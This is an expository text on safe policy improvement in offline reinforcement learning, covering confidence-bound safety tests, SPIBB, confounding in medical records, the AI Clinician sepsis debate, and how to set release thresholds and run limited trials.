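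A policy usually changes throughout training, so an operator might test it at intervals and deploy it as soon as it passes. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022), Radi, Hanna and colleagues studied this approach on Mountain Car. In each of ten rounds, they took 300 new trajectories from an existing controller, used 20 for further training and 280 for the test, and computed a 95% bound with the bootstrap. Using new test trajectories each time kept the policy from adapting to the test data.

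The experiment covered three learning algorithms and three estimators. Double DQN learned a policy better than the controller, and the tests based on model-based and weighted doubly robust estimates detected this in the fourth round. With weighted importance sampling, the test never detected an improvement under any learning algorithm, so an operator who used it would have kept the worse controller throughout.

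*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) is a longer study by the first author and two of the same colleagues. It measured how far the bounds were from the policy's true performance on Mountain Car, where the policy loses one point per step. For Double DQN, the average gap was 49 points with weighted importance sampling, 8 with the model-based estimate and 6 with the doubly robust one. Weighted importance sampling did better when the learning algorithm imitated the controller, because the weights stayed close to 1, but a policy that imitates the controller cannot improve on it much.

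Abdelwahed and colleagues also counted how often the bounds on Mountain Car were too high. This error rate stayed within 5% for most methods and slightly exceeded it for two in some rounds. With 40 runs per method, one error changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, so there are too few runs to distinguish a true error rate of 5% from one of 8%.

They note that the guarantee applies to each round separately and suggest relying on it only for the last round. This would be correct if the number of rounds were fixed in advance. But their procedure stops training the first time a policy passes, so the last round is always a pass. If the policy stayed below the baseline for all ten rounds and each test had a 5% chance of error, the operator would deploy a bad policy with a probability of about 40%, even with fresh test data in each round. To prevent this, the operator would need a stricter error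 level for each round, or a single test after training has ended.

Their sepsis study shows how hard the safety test is to apply to real records. They had 19,418 patients, used 70% for training, and tested the policy 20 times on the remaining 30%. The test set was too small to divide among the 20 tests, so they used all of it each time, which they acknowledge creates a multiple testing problem. The bound from the doubly robust estimate eventually rose above the clinicians' average return, but the bounds from the other two estimates did not. After 20 tests on the same patients, one favourable bound out of three is weak evidence that the policy is better than the clinicians.

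### Keeping to present practice where data are thin

The safety test accepts or rejects a whole policy, while a second group of methods limits where the policy may differ from current practice. One of these is *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), whose rule Microsoft Research's 2019 post *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* sums up as "if you don't know what you're doing, don't do it". Under SPIBB, the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy only where there are enough data to support the change.

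SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each situation and compares the count with a threshold, N∧. Suppose that in one situation the doctors gave treatment A to 600 patients, B to 300 and C to 100, and that the threshold is 200. There are too few cases of C, so the new policy keeps giving it to 10% of patients, as the doctors did. It gives the other 90% whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. Even if a few lucky cases made C look excellent, the policy would not give it to more patients.

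In the post, Microsoft Research compares SPIBB with other methods on a grid with 25 positions and four actions. Every method improved on the old policy on average, but in the worst 1% of runs, ordinary reinforcement learning was unreliable and SPIBB did best by a wide margin. RaMDP matched SPIBB's average but needed a very finely tuned hyperparameter and was unreliable with small datasets.

For such methods, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the more lenient kind of guarantee, which allows a loss of up to ζ relative to the behaviour policy. These methods do not test the resulting policy afterwards. The guarantee comes from the counts, so it depends on the threshold N∧. Lowering N∧ allows more changes but increases the possible loss, so this hyperparameter directly affects safety.

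SPIBB also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which a hospital can only estimate. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) tested SPIBB on data from a 10 × 10 grid, generated by an expert who acted perfectly except at a few positions, where he usually took the worst action. When SPIBB had to estimate the expert's policy, its results in the worst 5% of runs became much poorer.

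Their own method does not use these probabilities in training. It recommends an action only if the action appears at least N∧ times in that situation and its average return is at least as high as the situation's overall average. Situations with such an action are *decision points*. In all other situations, the method leaves the decision to whoever is in charge.

Sharma and colleagues use a constructed example to show why it helps to count actions rather than the situations that follow them. Suppose a treatment leads to many different later situations, each rare but nearly all good. A method that penalises rare situations will reject the treatment, even though the records may contain hundreds of patients who received it and did well, which is enough evidence to recommend it.

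They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\rho(\pi_{\text{new}})-\rho(\pi_b)\;\ge\;-\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{C}{\delta}}$$

where V_max is the highest possible return and C is the number of combinations of situation and action that appear at least N∧ times. Earlier guarantees depend on the number of all possible combinations, which is often far larger.

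This guarantee is still too weak to settle a decision like Michigan's. With 60 situations and two actions, C is at most 120. If returns lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and the threshold is 1,000 cases, the formula allows a loss of up to 8.8, although no policy can lose more than 1. To limit the loss to one percentage point of survival, every combination of situation and action would need about 780 million cases. The method may be much safer in practice than the formula guarantees, but the hospital could not use the formula to show that.

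The two approaches work well together, because a policy that rarely departs from current practice is easier to test. A hospital could use SPIBB or decision points to find the candidate and then run the safety test on separate records. The test's guarantee would hold even if the threshold N∧ were poorly chosen.

Sharma and colleagues applied a version of their method that compares each patient with similar past patients to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method they compared that had higher estimated performance than the doctors. Doctors could review the few changes it proposed before anyone adopted it, which would be much harder with a policy that changes most decisions.

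Counting works only if situations repeat. With dozens of measurements per patient, almost every recorded situation is unique, so someone has to group similar ones first, as the Michigan team did. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that standard safe improvement methods, including SPIBB and the 2015 algorithm, do not learn such a grouping. This is a serious limitation for SPIBB because a poor grouping can put patients who need different treatment in the same count. A poor grouping is less of a problem for the safety test because it affects the candidate policy but does not invalidate a bound that uses correct importance weights.

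With any of these methods, a policy can improve the average result and still occasionally do something dangerous. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a *shield*, which removes actions that could lead to states someone has marked as unsafe. They build the shield from the historical data and use it while improving the policy, so that with high probability the new policy is both safe in this sense and better than the old one. In their experiments, the shield improved both the average and the worst results, especially with little data. To use a shield, a hospital would have to specify the unsafe states in advance, such as blood pressure below a chosen limit.

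## When the guarantee fails

The safety test keeps the chance of releasing a bad policy at or below δ only if several assumptions hold. An analyst can make sure nobody reuses the test data, but may not be able to check the other assumptions from the records.

Collecting more records does not help when one of these assumptions is false. The lower bound moves closer to the estimate as records accumulate, so if a false assumption makes the estimate too high on average, the bound will eventually exceed the policy's true performance.

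### Changing conditions

In the one-decision example, the candidate passes the test with 800 records because its lower bound is 0.46 and the doctors' policy performs at 0.40. The candidate gives treatment B to 75% of patients instead of 25%. Suppose bacteria then become resistant to B and its success rate falls from 70% to 20%, while A's stays at 30%. The candidate's performance drops to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.225, below the 0.275 the doctors' policy would have achieved. The test overestimated the candidate's performance because the candidate relies on the treatment that got worse. If B had improved instead, the test would have underestimated it.

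Machines change too, as in Thomas's example of a robot whose parts have worn since the data were recorded. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the real problem differs from the one they assumed, and mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. A hospital could similarly use only its latest records, but with fewer records, the lower bound on the policy's performance would drop.

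A bound on the difference between the two policies can remain correct under some changes that might invalidate a bound on the candidate's performance alone. If a hard winter lowers the success rate of both treatments by 10 percentage points, the candidate falls to 0.50 and the doctors' policy to 0.30, so the candidate is still better by 0.20. Neither bound protects against resistance to a single drug.

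Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InvEvolve*, add an explicit allowance for change. They use a language model to write rules for ordering stock as short, readable programs. They replay past demand to see how much each rule would have saved compared with a reference policy. The saving in the next period may differ because demand changes, so they define a gap

$$\xi=\sup_{f}\left|\mathbb E_{\text{future}}[f]-\mathbb E_{\text{replay}}[f]\right|$$

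where each f gives the saving of one policy over another for a given course of demand. The gap ξ is thus the most that any average saving could change between replay and deployment. They release a policy only if the lower bound L on its replayed saving is at least ξ. If the bound is correct, then

$$\text{future saving}\;\ge\;\text{replayed saving}-\xi\;\ge\;L-\xi\;\ge\;0$$

For example, if L is $600 a week and ξ is $400, the new policy will save at least $200 a week. If ξ is $800, the firm keeps the reference policy.

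A hospital could use the same rule. In the one-decision example, the lower bound exceeds the baseline by 0.06, which is enough to cover a fall in B's success rate from 70% to 62%. If the hospital thinks a larger fall is plausible, it should not release the policy on this evidence.

ξ is hard to choose because it depends on a future nobody has observed. Huang and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate it from historical data, but these may miss a change unlike any in the past. The language model also receives earlier replay results before it writes the next rule, so Huang and colleagues have to assume that the confidence bounds remain valid despite this feedback.

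Their formal bound subtracts a margin of

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{m}}$$

from the average saving, where B is the largest possible saving or loss, N is the number of comparisons and m is the number of replayed histories. With 125 comparisons, 100 histories and δ = 0.05, the margin is 41% of B. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues adjusted this margin for short histories and used a practical estimate of ξ, so the results do not test the formal guarantee. The new policies beat the best of five standard ones in 25 of 30 simulated cases, and in 67% of cases with real retail data. These figures measure how often the method finds an improvement. They do not show how often it released a policy worse than its reference.

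### Wrong probabilities for the behaviour policy

A hospital can only estimate the doctors' probabilities, and any error in them changes the weights. Suppose the doctors give B to 25% of patients, but the hospital estimates 20% from its model of their choices. The weight for B is then 0.75/0.20 = 3.75 instead of 3, and the weight for A is 0.31 instead of 0.33. The importance sampling estimate averages 0.73, although the candidate's true performance is 0.60.

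With 800 test records in the expected proportions, the truncated inequality gives a lower bound of 0.55, still below the true performance, but with 10,000 records the bound rises to 0.69, which is above it. If the model's figure for the doctors had instead been 30%, the estimate would average 0.52 and the test would be too conservative.

The error compounds over longer trajectories. If each patient receives ten such treatments, the same mistake raises the average estimate to about 3.0, even though no return can exceed 1. A hospital can check for the mistake by averaging the weights, because correct weights average 1. Here the average is 1.17 for one decision and 4.9 for ten. With many decisions, however, the average varies so much by chance that the hospital may not notice the problem.

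Weighted importance sampling removes most of the error in this example and gives an estimate of 0.62, but the hospital would then have to replace the truncated inequality with the bootstrap. Corrupted data can invalidate either version of the test, because falsely recorded successes with large weights raise the estimate.

### Causes missing from the records

Weights can average exactly 1 and still be wrong. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. A drug improves survival in both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

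| Patients | Number | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, given the drug | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Severe, not given the drug | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Mild, given the drug | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Mild, not given the drug | 400 | 360 | 90% |

If the records omit severity, they show only that 335 of the 500 treated patients survived (67%), compared with 410 of the 500 untreated patients (82%). The drug seems harmful because the patients who received it were sicker, which makes severity a confounder.

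One candidate policy never gives the drug. According to the records, doctors withhold it half the time, so each untreated patient has a weight of 2 and each treated patient has a weight of 0. The candidate's estimated survival rate is 410 × 2/1,000 = 82%, compared with 74.5% for the doctors' policy. With 2,000 test records in the same proportions, the truncated inequality gives a lower bound of 75%, so the candidate passes. But if nobody received the drug, 50% of severe patients and 90% of mild ones would survive, or 70% overall. Deploying the candidate would therefore cause 45 more deaths per 1,000 patients than the doctors' policy.

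A policy that always gives the drug would raise survival to 77.5%. Its estimate is only 67%, so the test would reject it.

If the records included severity, the hospital could use the correct weights. Doctors withhold the drug from 20% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones, so the weights for untreated patients are 5 and 1.25. The estimate would then be (50 × 5 + 360 × 1.25)/1,000 = 70%, the correct value.

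Importance sampling can work even when part of the patient's condition is hidden, but only if the doctors did not act on the hidden part. Here they could see how ill each patient was. The error can also make a treatment look better than it is, as when doctors reserve a risky operation for patients strong enough to survive it.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out that no statistical calculation can confirm that the records contain every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do. Even a recorded confounder can disappear when analysts group similar patients, because a group may mix severe and mild cases.

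The grouping can also change the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues divided the conditions of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, into 100 groups. They repeated the grouping four times from different random starting points, and the resulting policies agreed with the original policy on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to about 14%. If the hospital uses the same groups to estimate the doctors' probabilities, a poor grouping can produce a poor policy and also invalidate the safety test.

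A hospital can calculate how much confounding its result could withstand. Suppose every true weight is at least the recorded weight divided by some number Γ. Returns are never negative, so the candidate's true performance is at least the original lower bound divided by Γ. In the one-decision example, the lower bound is 0.46 and the passing threshold is 0.40, so the candidate still passes if Γ is no more than 0.46/0.40 = 1.15. In the drug example, untreated mild patients have a recorded weight of 2 and a true weight of 1.25, so Γ is 1.6. Dividing the 75% bound by 1.6 gives 47%, so the harmful policy fails.

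The records cannot show how large Γ is, so choosing a value for it also requires medical judgement. The standard is hard to meet for long treatments because the factors multiply. If each of ten decisions can change the weight by a factor of 1.15, the bound has to be divided by about 4.

### Actions missing from the records

When returns are non-negative, actions that nobody took can only lower the average importance sampling estimate.

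Weighted importance sampling lacks this protection. In an example adapted from Thomas, every recorded patient received treatment A and recovered. The candidate policy gives half the patients A and the other half C, a new treatment that always fails, so its true performance is 0.5. Each recorded patient has a weight of 0.5 and a return of 1, so ordinary importance sampling correctly gives 0.5. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights and gives 1. If C always worked, the true performance would be 1 and the ordinary estimate would still be 0.5, so the hospital might miss an improvement but would not be misled into deploying a bad policy.

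A learned value function can also overestimate an action missing from the data, because it has to extrapolate from other cases. Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died. The records had almost no examples of what happens without treatment, so the algorithm rated withholding treatment above treatments with known poor results.

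Fitted Q evaluation could produce the same error, since it would also rely on guesses. The best protection is to bar actions with little data before training, as Lee and colleagues did in Michigan, and to use ordinary importance weights in the final test.

Leaving an action out of the set a policy can choose from causes a different error. When Gottesman and colleagues let a policy decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care but had no other way to provide it. The overuse disappeared when they also let it give fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure.

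### Rewards and rare disasters

The test can be correct about the return and still approve a harmful policy if the return measures the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital rewards a policy for keeping blood pressure above a target. A new policy meets the target in 90% of patients instead of 70% by giving more fluid, but the extra fluid damages organs and lowers survival from 80% to 78%. The new policy will pass the test because it improves the return.

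Designers often discover such problems only after seeing what a program does, and then adjust the reward. In 2015, Thomas knew of no specific solution other than this trial and error, which a hospital wants to avoid. A hospital can reduce the risk by rewarding the outcome it cares about, such as survival, instead of a substitute that is easier to measure. But the reward then arrives later, which makes it harder to tell which decisions helped.

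An average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose the present policy has an average return of 0.80, and a candidate averages 0.82 for most patients but kills one in 1,000 through a reaction that the present policy never causes. The candidate's overall average is about 0.819, so it can pass.

The hospital could score such a death −100, an ordinary failure 0 and a success 1. But the truncated inequality requires returns between 0 and 1, and rescaling them would reduce the difference between failure and success to about 0.01. The random variation in the weights would then make ordinary improvements hard to detect. In the one-decision example, even if no disaster occurred, showing that the candidate is better with Student's t would take about 900,000 records, compared with 86 on the original scale.

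In *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, Thomas and a different group of colleagues instead put a separate constraint on each kind of harm. The user defines a measure g_i that is positive when harm i is unacceptable, and chooses an allowed error rate δ_i for it. The algorithm A must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g_i(A(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta_i\qquad\text{for every }i$$

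It computes an upper confidence bound on each g_i from held-out data and returns a solution only if no bound is above zero. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable.

They applied this method to insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which causes damage over years, while too much can make it dangerously low within hours. They required that a new dosing policy not make low blood sugar more common. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm sometimes proposed policies that made it more common, whereas the constrained algorithm improved treatment while keeping the chance of this error low. Because the patients were simulated, the experiment shows that the method can work, but not that its policies are safe for real patients.

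A separate constraint still needs enough data to detect the harm. If a hospital ran a policy on 3,000 patients and saw no disasters, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the disaster rate is below about one in 1,000. Using historical data instead would take more records, about 7,000 in the one-decision example by the rule of thumb for importance weights. The hospital also has to think of the harm in advance, because a constraint on low blood sugar does not prevent a different side effect.

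### The AI Clinician

Several of these problems arose in a dispute over a policy for treating sepsis. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about when to give each and how much. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy for these decisions, learned from intensive-care records. The policy divides patients' conditions into 750 situations and recommends doses every four hours. Returns were based on survival to 90 days and ranged from −100 to +100.

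They claimed that the policy's estimated value was, on average, reliably higher than that of the doctors' treatment. They also claimed that, in a large group of patients not used for training, deaths were lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's recommendations.

Gottesman and colleagues had already shown why both kinds of evidence can mislead. Their paper warned about the methods several months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, and three people worked on both. They trained a similar policy on records of 19,275 sepsis patients and plotted the death rate against the difference between the dose patients received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest death rate where the two doses matched.

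They then drew the same graph for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Both also produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses given, so a large gap between the recommended and actual dose usually just meant that the patient had received a large dose. Fewer deaths among patients whose doses matched are therefore weak evidence that the recommendations were good.

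The estimates of the policy's value were also fragile. On average, only about 25 of 3,855 test patients had received the treatment that the learned policy recommended at every step, so importance sampling gave all the others a weight of zero. Those 25 had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a nonzero weight.

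Ordinary importance sampling produced estimates far outside the possible range of −100 to +100. One weighted method ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all others, because the only patients whose treatment matched it were well enough to need neither drugs nor fluids. The model-based estimate was about 70, although a value of 50 would have meant that nobody died.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained their own version on 5,366 patients and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Their version's recommendations also seemed wrong for one patient with very low blood pressure. They objected, too, to giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

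Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that these results came from a different model and a much smaller group, limited to patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. That is a fair reason not to call the new results a failed replication. They also rightly argued that one patient's case is weak evidence, particularly when the patient's doctors had tolerated such low blood pressure for more than ten hours.

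Their answer about the no-drug policy is less convincing. They say it scores well because the estimate counts only the healthiest patients, and argue that their own policy cannot benefit from this bias because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This makes it unlikely that their policy scored well by matching untreated patients, but the patients whose treatment matches it may be unusual in other ways, as the short stays in Gottesman's data suggest. By explaining the no-drug policy's score this way, they also concede that the estimator can rank a plainly bad policy above the doctors.

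Komorowski and colleagues defended their model of how patients respond by simulating the doctors' policy in it. The model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. This check is useful for catching gross errors, but it is little evidence that the model's predictions are accurate for a policy that treats patients differently. In the earlier drug example, a model that omits severity would reproduce the doctors' 74.5% survival rate exactly, yet it would predict 82% survival for a policy that never gives the drug, when the true rate is 70%.

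They also pointed out that they had barred rare actions. But in 237 of the 750 situations, doctors had chosen the recommended action no more than 5% of the time. If the policy always takes the recommended action, every match with a doctor's choice in those situations multiplies the patient's weight by at least 20, so a few patients can dominate the estimate.

They computed their confidence interval using the bootstrap with weighted importance sampling, and cited the 2015 work to justify it. They acknowledged that the interval may be biased. Thomas and colleagues had called this version of the test only semi-safe, and it is weakest when few patients' treatments match the candidate policy.

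In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the graph of deaths against dose gaps. A patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little had counted as a perfect match, because the two gaps cancelled out. They redrew the graph using the total size of the gaps, but the confounding remains because sicker patients still tend to receive larger doses.

Komorowski and colleagues had some support from randomised trials on the medical question. One trial had found that giving vasopressors earlier brought shock under control more often, and a small trial of restricting fluids had pointed towards a benefit. The AI Clinician also favours more vasopressors and less fluid, so its general direction is plausible. But these trials did not test its recommendations for individual patients. The researchers agreed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical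 use and needed prospective testing, which follows patients from the time of the decision.

Later research has examined how doctors respond to such advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied whether clinicians accepted recommendations from a model based on the AI Clinician. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) asked critical-care physicians to choose treatments for sepsis cases and compared their choices with experts' ratings. It counted plans mentioned in the advice, similar plans and all other plans separately, because advice can influence doctors who do not follow it exactly. In deployment, patients receive the treatments that doctors choose after seeing the advice, and these may perform differently from the policy that the hospital tested. Neither kind of study can show whether the recommendations save lives.

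A trial could settle that question fairly quickly if the most optimistic estimates are right. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* cites an estimate that models like the AI Clinician could reduce deaths from about 13% to 5%. By the standard sample-size calculation used earlier, a trial would need about 200 patients in each group to detect a difference that large. It would need many more patients if doctors often ignored the advice or the real benefit were smaller.

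## Setting the thresholds and gathering more evidence

The safety test needs a baseline and an allowed error rate, and the historical data cannot supply either. Both should depend on what the hospital would lose by deploying a worse policy and by rejecting a better one.

The baseline is usually the current policy's performance, but it can be set higher to account for the costs of switching, such as retraining staff. For example, a hospital might require a new policy to save at least two more lives per 1,000 patients, which puts the baseline 0.2 percentage points above the current survival rate. In the Michigan diuretic study, the estimated gain in survival was 0.52 points, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.05. If the errors in that estimate are roughly normally distributed, the data support some improvement with 97% confidence, but an improvement of at least 0.2 points with only 88%.

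A hospital could also set the baseline slightly below current practice if the new policy has another advantage, such as a lower cost. The Michigan data support, with about 99% confidence, the claim that the policy loses no more than 0.1 points.

### A fixed limit or an expected cost

With a fixed error limit, the hospital chooses δ in advance and rejects any policy whose lower bound misses the baseline. An *expected-cost rule* instead weighs the possible gains and losses by their probabilities. Let Δ be the candidate's true advantage over present practice, and let λ be the number of prevented deaths that the hospital would need to justify causing one. The rule releases the policy if

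$$\mathbb E[\max(\Delta,0)]\;>\;\lambda\,\mathbb E[\max(-\Delta,0)]$$

The two rules can disagree. Suppose that, before seeing the Michigan data, the hospital considered every size of effect equally likely. For a year with 6,805 stays, the left-hand side is about 36 lives saved, and the expectation on the right is about 0.2 extra deaths. Under the expected-cost rule, the hospital would release the policy unless λ is above 160. Under a fixed limit of 1%, it would reject the policy, because there is a 3% chance that the policy is slightly worse than the doctors.

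However, the expected-cost rule depends on what the hospital believed beforehand. Suppose earlier policies trained in the same way had performed one percentage point worse than the doctors on average, with a standard deviation of half a point. Combining this experience with the Michigan data lowers the expected gain from 0.52 points to 0.17 and raises the chance that the policy is worse than the doctors to about 25%. The rule would now reject the policy if λ were above about 6.

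The main advantage of a fixed limit is that it needs no such beliefs. A team that is optimistic about its own policy cannot make the test easier to pass, and an outsider can check whether the team followed the rule. But a fixed limit allows the same 5% chance of error whether a bad policy would kill one patient in 10,000 or one in ten. It also does not account for the patients who would have benefited from a rejected policy.

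A hospital can combine the two rules by using costs to choose the baseline and δ before it sees the test results, then applying them as fixed limits. Neither rule protects against confounding, which can bias the estimate both use.

### How many released policies are bad

With an allowed error rate of 5%, the share of released policies that are bad can be much higher than 5%. Suppose a hospital tests 100 candidates, ten of which are better than current practice. If good candidates pass 80% of the time and bad ones 5%, the hospital releases eight good policies and 4.5 bad ones on average, so 4.5/12.5 = 36% of the released policies are bad.

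In general, if a share g of candidates is good and good candidates pass with probability β, the share of released policies that are bad is

$$\frac{(1-g)\,\delta}{(1-g)\,\delta+g\,\beta}$$

Fragile tuning lowers g, the share of candidate policies that are good, so more of the released policies are bad. With the same test, the share of released policies that are bad rises from 6% when half the candidates are good to 75% when only one in 50 is good.

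A stricter δ lets fewer bad policies through, but it also rejects more good ones. The table shows the average results for 100 candidates, ten of them good, assuming that estimates are normally distributed and bad candidates pass as often as δ allows. The last two columns give the net benefit, counting each good policy released as +1 and each bad one as −1 or −5.

| δ | Good released | Bad released | Share bad | Net benefit, bad = −1 | Net benefit, bad = −5 |
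|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9 | 9.0 | 50% | −0.1 | −36.1 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 4.5 | 36% | 3.5 | −14.5 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 0.9 | 14% | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 0.09 | 3% | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Of these four values, 1% is best if a bad policy does as much harm as a good policy does good, and 0.1% is best if a bad policy does five times as much harm as a good policy does good. In the second case, the conventional 5% would do more harm than good.

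These figures are pessimistic because they assume that every bad policy passes 5% of the time, which is the maximum. Suppose the baseline is 0.40 and the estimate has a standard error of 0.05. A policy that performs just below 0.40 passes about 5% of the time, but one at 0.35 passes 0.4% of the time and one at 0.30 about 0.01%. If all 90 bad candidates performed at 0.35, only 4% of released policies would be bad. The bad policies that pass are therefore mostly those only slightly worse than the baseline, which do less harm.

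This reassurance is weaker for a policy that differs greatly from current practice, because its estimate is noisier. With a standard error of 0.5, a policy at 0.30 would still pass about 3% of the time.

### Keeping the present policy for now

If a candidate policy fails the test, the hospital can keep treating patients as before and collect more evidence about the policy rather than discard it. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the new evidence is to change the decision.

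Suppose the Michigan hospital would use the policy for ten years, and that waiting one year would show for certain whether it is better. If the hospital had no prior reason to doubt the policy, deploying it immediately would save about 354 lives on average, and waiting would save about 320. If the hospital took into account the poor record of earlier policies described above, deploying immediately would save about 113 and waiting about 123. So waiting is better only if there is substantial doubt about the policy, and waiting would have less of an advantage if the year's evidence were not conclusive.

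The hospital needs a different kind of evidence to detect confounding. Another year of ordinary records would not be conclusive, because any confounding in the old records would also affect the new ones.

An accurate simulator can expose the policy to emergencies that are rare in the records. But a simulator fitted to those records would repeat any confounding in them.

The hospital can also run the policy in *shadow mode*, where it receives each patient's data and records what it would do, but the doctors do not see its recommendations. This can reveal missing data, impossible doses and situations unlike those in training. It also shows how often the policy disagrees with the doctors. Asking doctors afterwards why they chose differently may uncover information missing from the records.

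Silent running cannot show what would have happened if the doctors had followed the policy, because nobody received the treatment it recommended. However, the new records reflect current conditions and can serve as fresh test data for a candidate policy the team finalized beforehand.

### Limited trials

Only a trial measures the policy's effects directly. If the hospital tosses a coin to decide whether a patient's treatment follows the policy, severity and other hidden causes cannot influence the choice. The hospital also knows the probability of each choice, so it can reuse the data to evaluate later policies without estimating those probabilities. Gazi and colleagues recommend planning for this reuse. They describe reinforcement learning in practice as repeated cycles of running a program, analysing the data, and replacing the program with a revised one.

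The estimated Michigan gain is so small that confirming it would take a trial with about 32,000 patients in each group, or more than nine years of admissions, by the standard sample-size calculation used earlier. But the policy differs from the doctors' usual practice in only two of 60 situations, so the hospital could randomise only the patients who reach one of those two.

Suppose one patient in ten does, and that 20% of these patients die under present practice. If the whole gain comes from them, their death rate falls by 5.2 percentage points, and about 830 patients in each group are enough. The hospital would admit that many eligible patients in about two and a half years.

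A *stopping rule* limits the harm if the policy turns out to be bad. One simple rule keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the usual death rate is 6.2% and the hospital wants to detect a doubling to 12.4%:

1. After each death in the policy group, multiply the score by 12.4/6.2 = 2.
2. After each survival, multiply it by 87.6/93.8 = 0.934.
3. Stop the trial if the score reaches 20.

If the policy is no worse than usual practice, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, for the same reason as in the betting bound. If the policy doubles the death rate, the rule stops the trial after an average of about 125 patients and about eight extra deaths. If the death rate is 25%, the trial stops after about 27 patients.

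The rule works less well when outcomes take time to observe. If ten patients join each day and the hospital learns each result after a month, about 300 people will have received the new treatment before the first result arrives. The rule also assumes that the usual death rate stays at 6.2%, so extra deaths in a bad winter could stop the trial of a good policy. Comparing the two groups of the trial with each other avoids this problem but requires more patients.

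### Dividing a budget of live trials

An operator who can afford some live trials could spend them on comparing candidates or on training one of them further. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose doing both. They trained 16 policies on each of 16 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, using four algorithms with four settings each. Their method then works in rounds:

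1. Choose the policy with the most optimistic forecast. At first the forecasts are equal, so fitted Q evaluation sets the order.
2. Train it on 10,000 live steps, then measure its performance on another 10,000.
3. Fit a simple model to its scores so far and simulate 100 possible futures.
4. At each future round, take the 95th percentile of these simulated scores. The highest of these values is the policy's new forecast.
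5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the policy with the highest measured score.

The table gives average results on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy obtainable with the same budget.

| Use of the live steps | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (fitted Q evaluation chooses the policy) | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Further training of that policy only | 36.7 | 55.0 |
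| Evaluation of all 16 policies only | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Both, divided adaptively | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Some scores fall with the larger budget because a larger budget raises the standard of comparison. With 160,000 steps, the adaptive method has only eight rounds, so it can try at most half of the 16 policies, yet it beat evaluating all of them equally. Its advantage varied, and on the two-legged walking robot it did no better than evaluation alone. Further training did badly partly because it started from the policy chosen by fitted Q evaluation, which was usually poor. With the smaller budget, the best policy before any live training scored 79.0, so live evaluation found a policy nearly as good as the best available.

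*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), tests an adaptive method on 23 datasets with a budget of a million steps. The method forecasts each policy's score by fitting a straight line to its recent results. It scored 82.3 on average, compared with 64.3 for training one randomly chosen policy and 63.1 for dividing the budget equally among all 16. It did worst on a four-legged robot and a swimming robot, where policies often went a long time without improving and the method could use up its budget looking for one that improved.

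An example in the follow-up shows how the number of training rounds affects the choice of policy. Each round of training the safer policy gives a score of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. Each round of training the riskier policy gives 3 or 2 with probability 0.1 each and otherwise 0. With three rounds, the best plan is to try the riskier policy first and switch to the safer one if it scores 0, since there is still time to recover.

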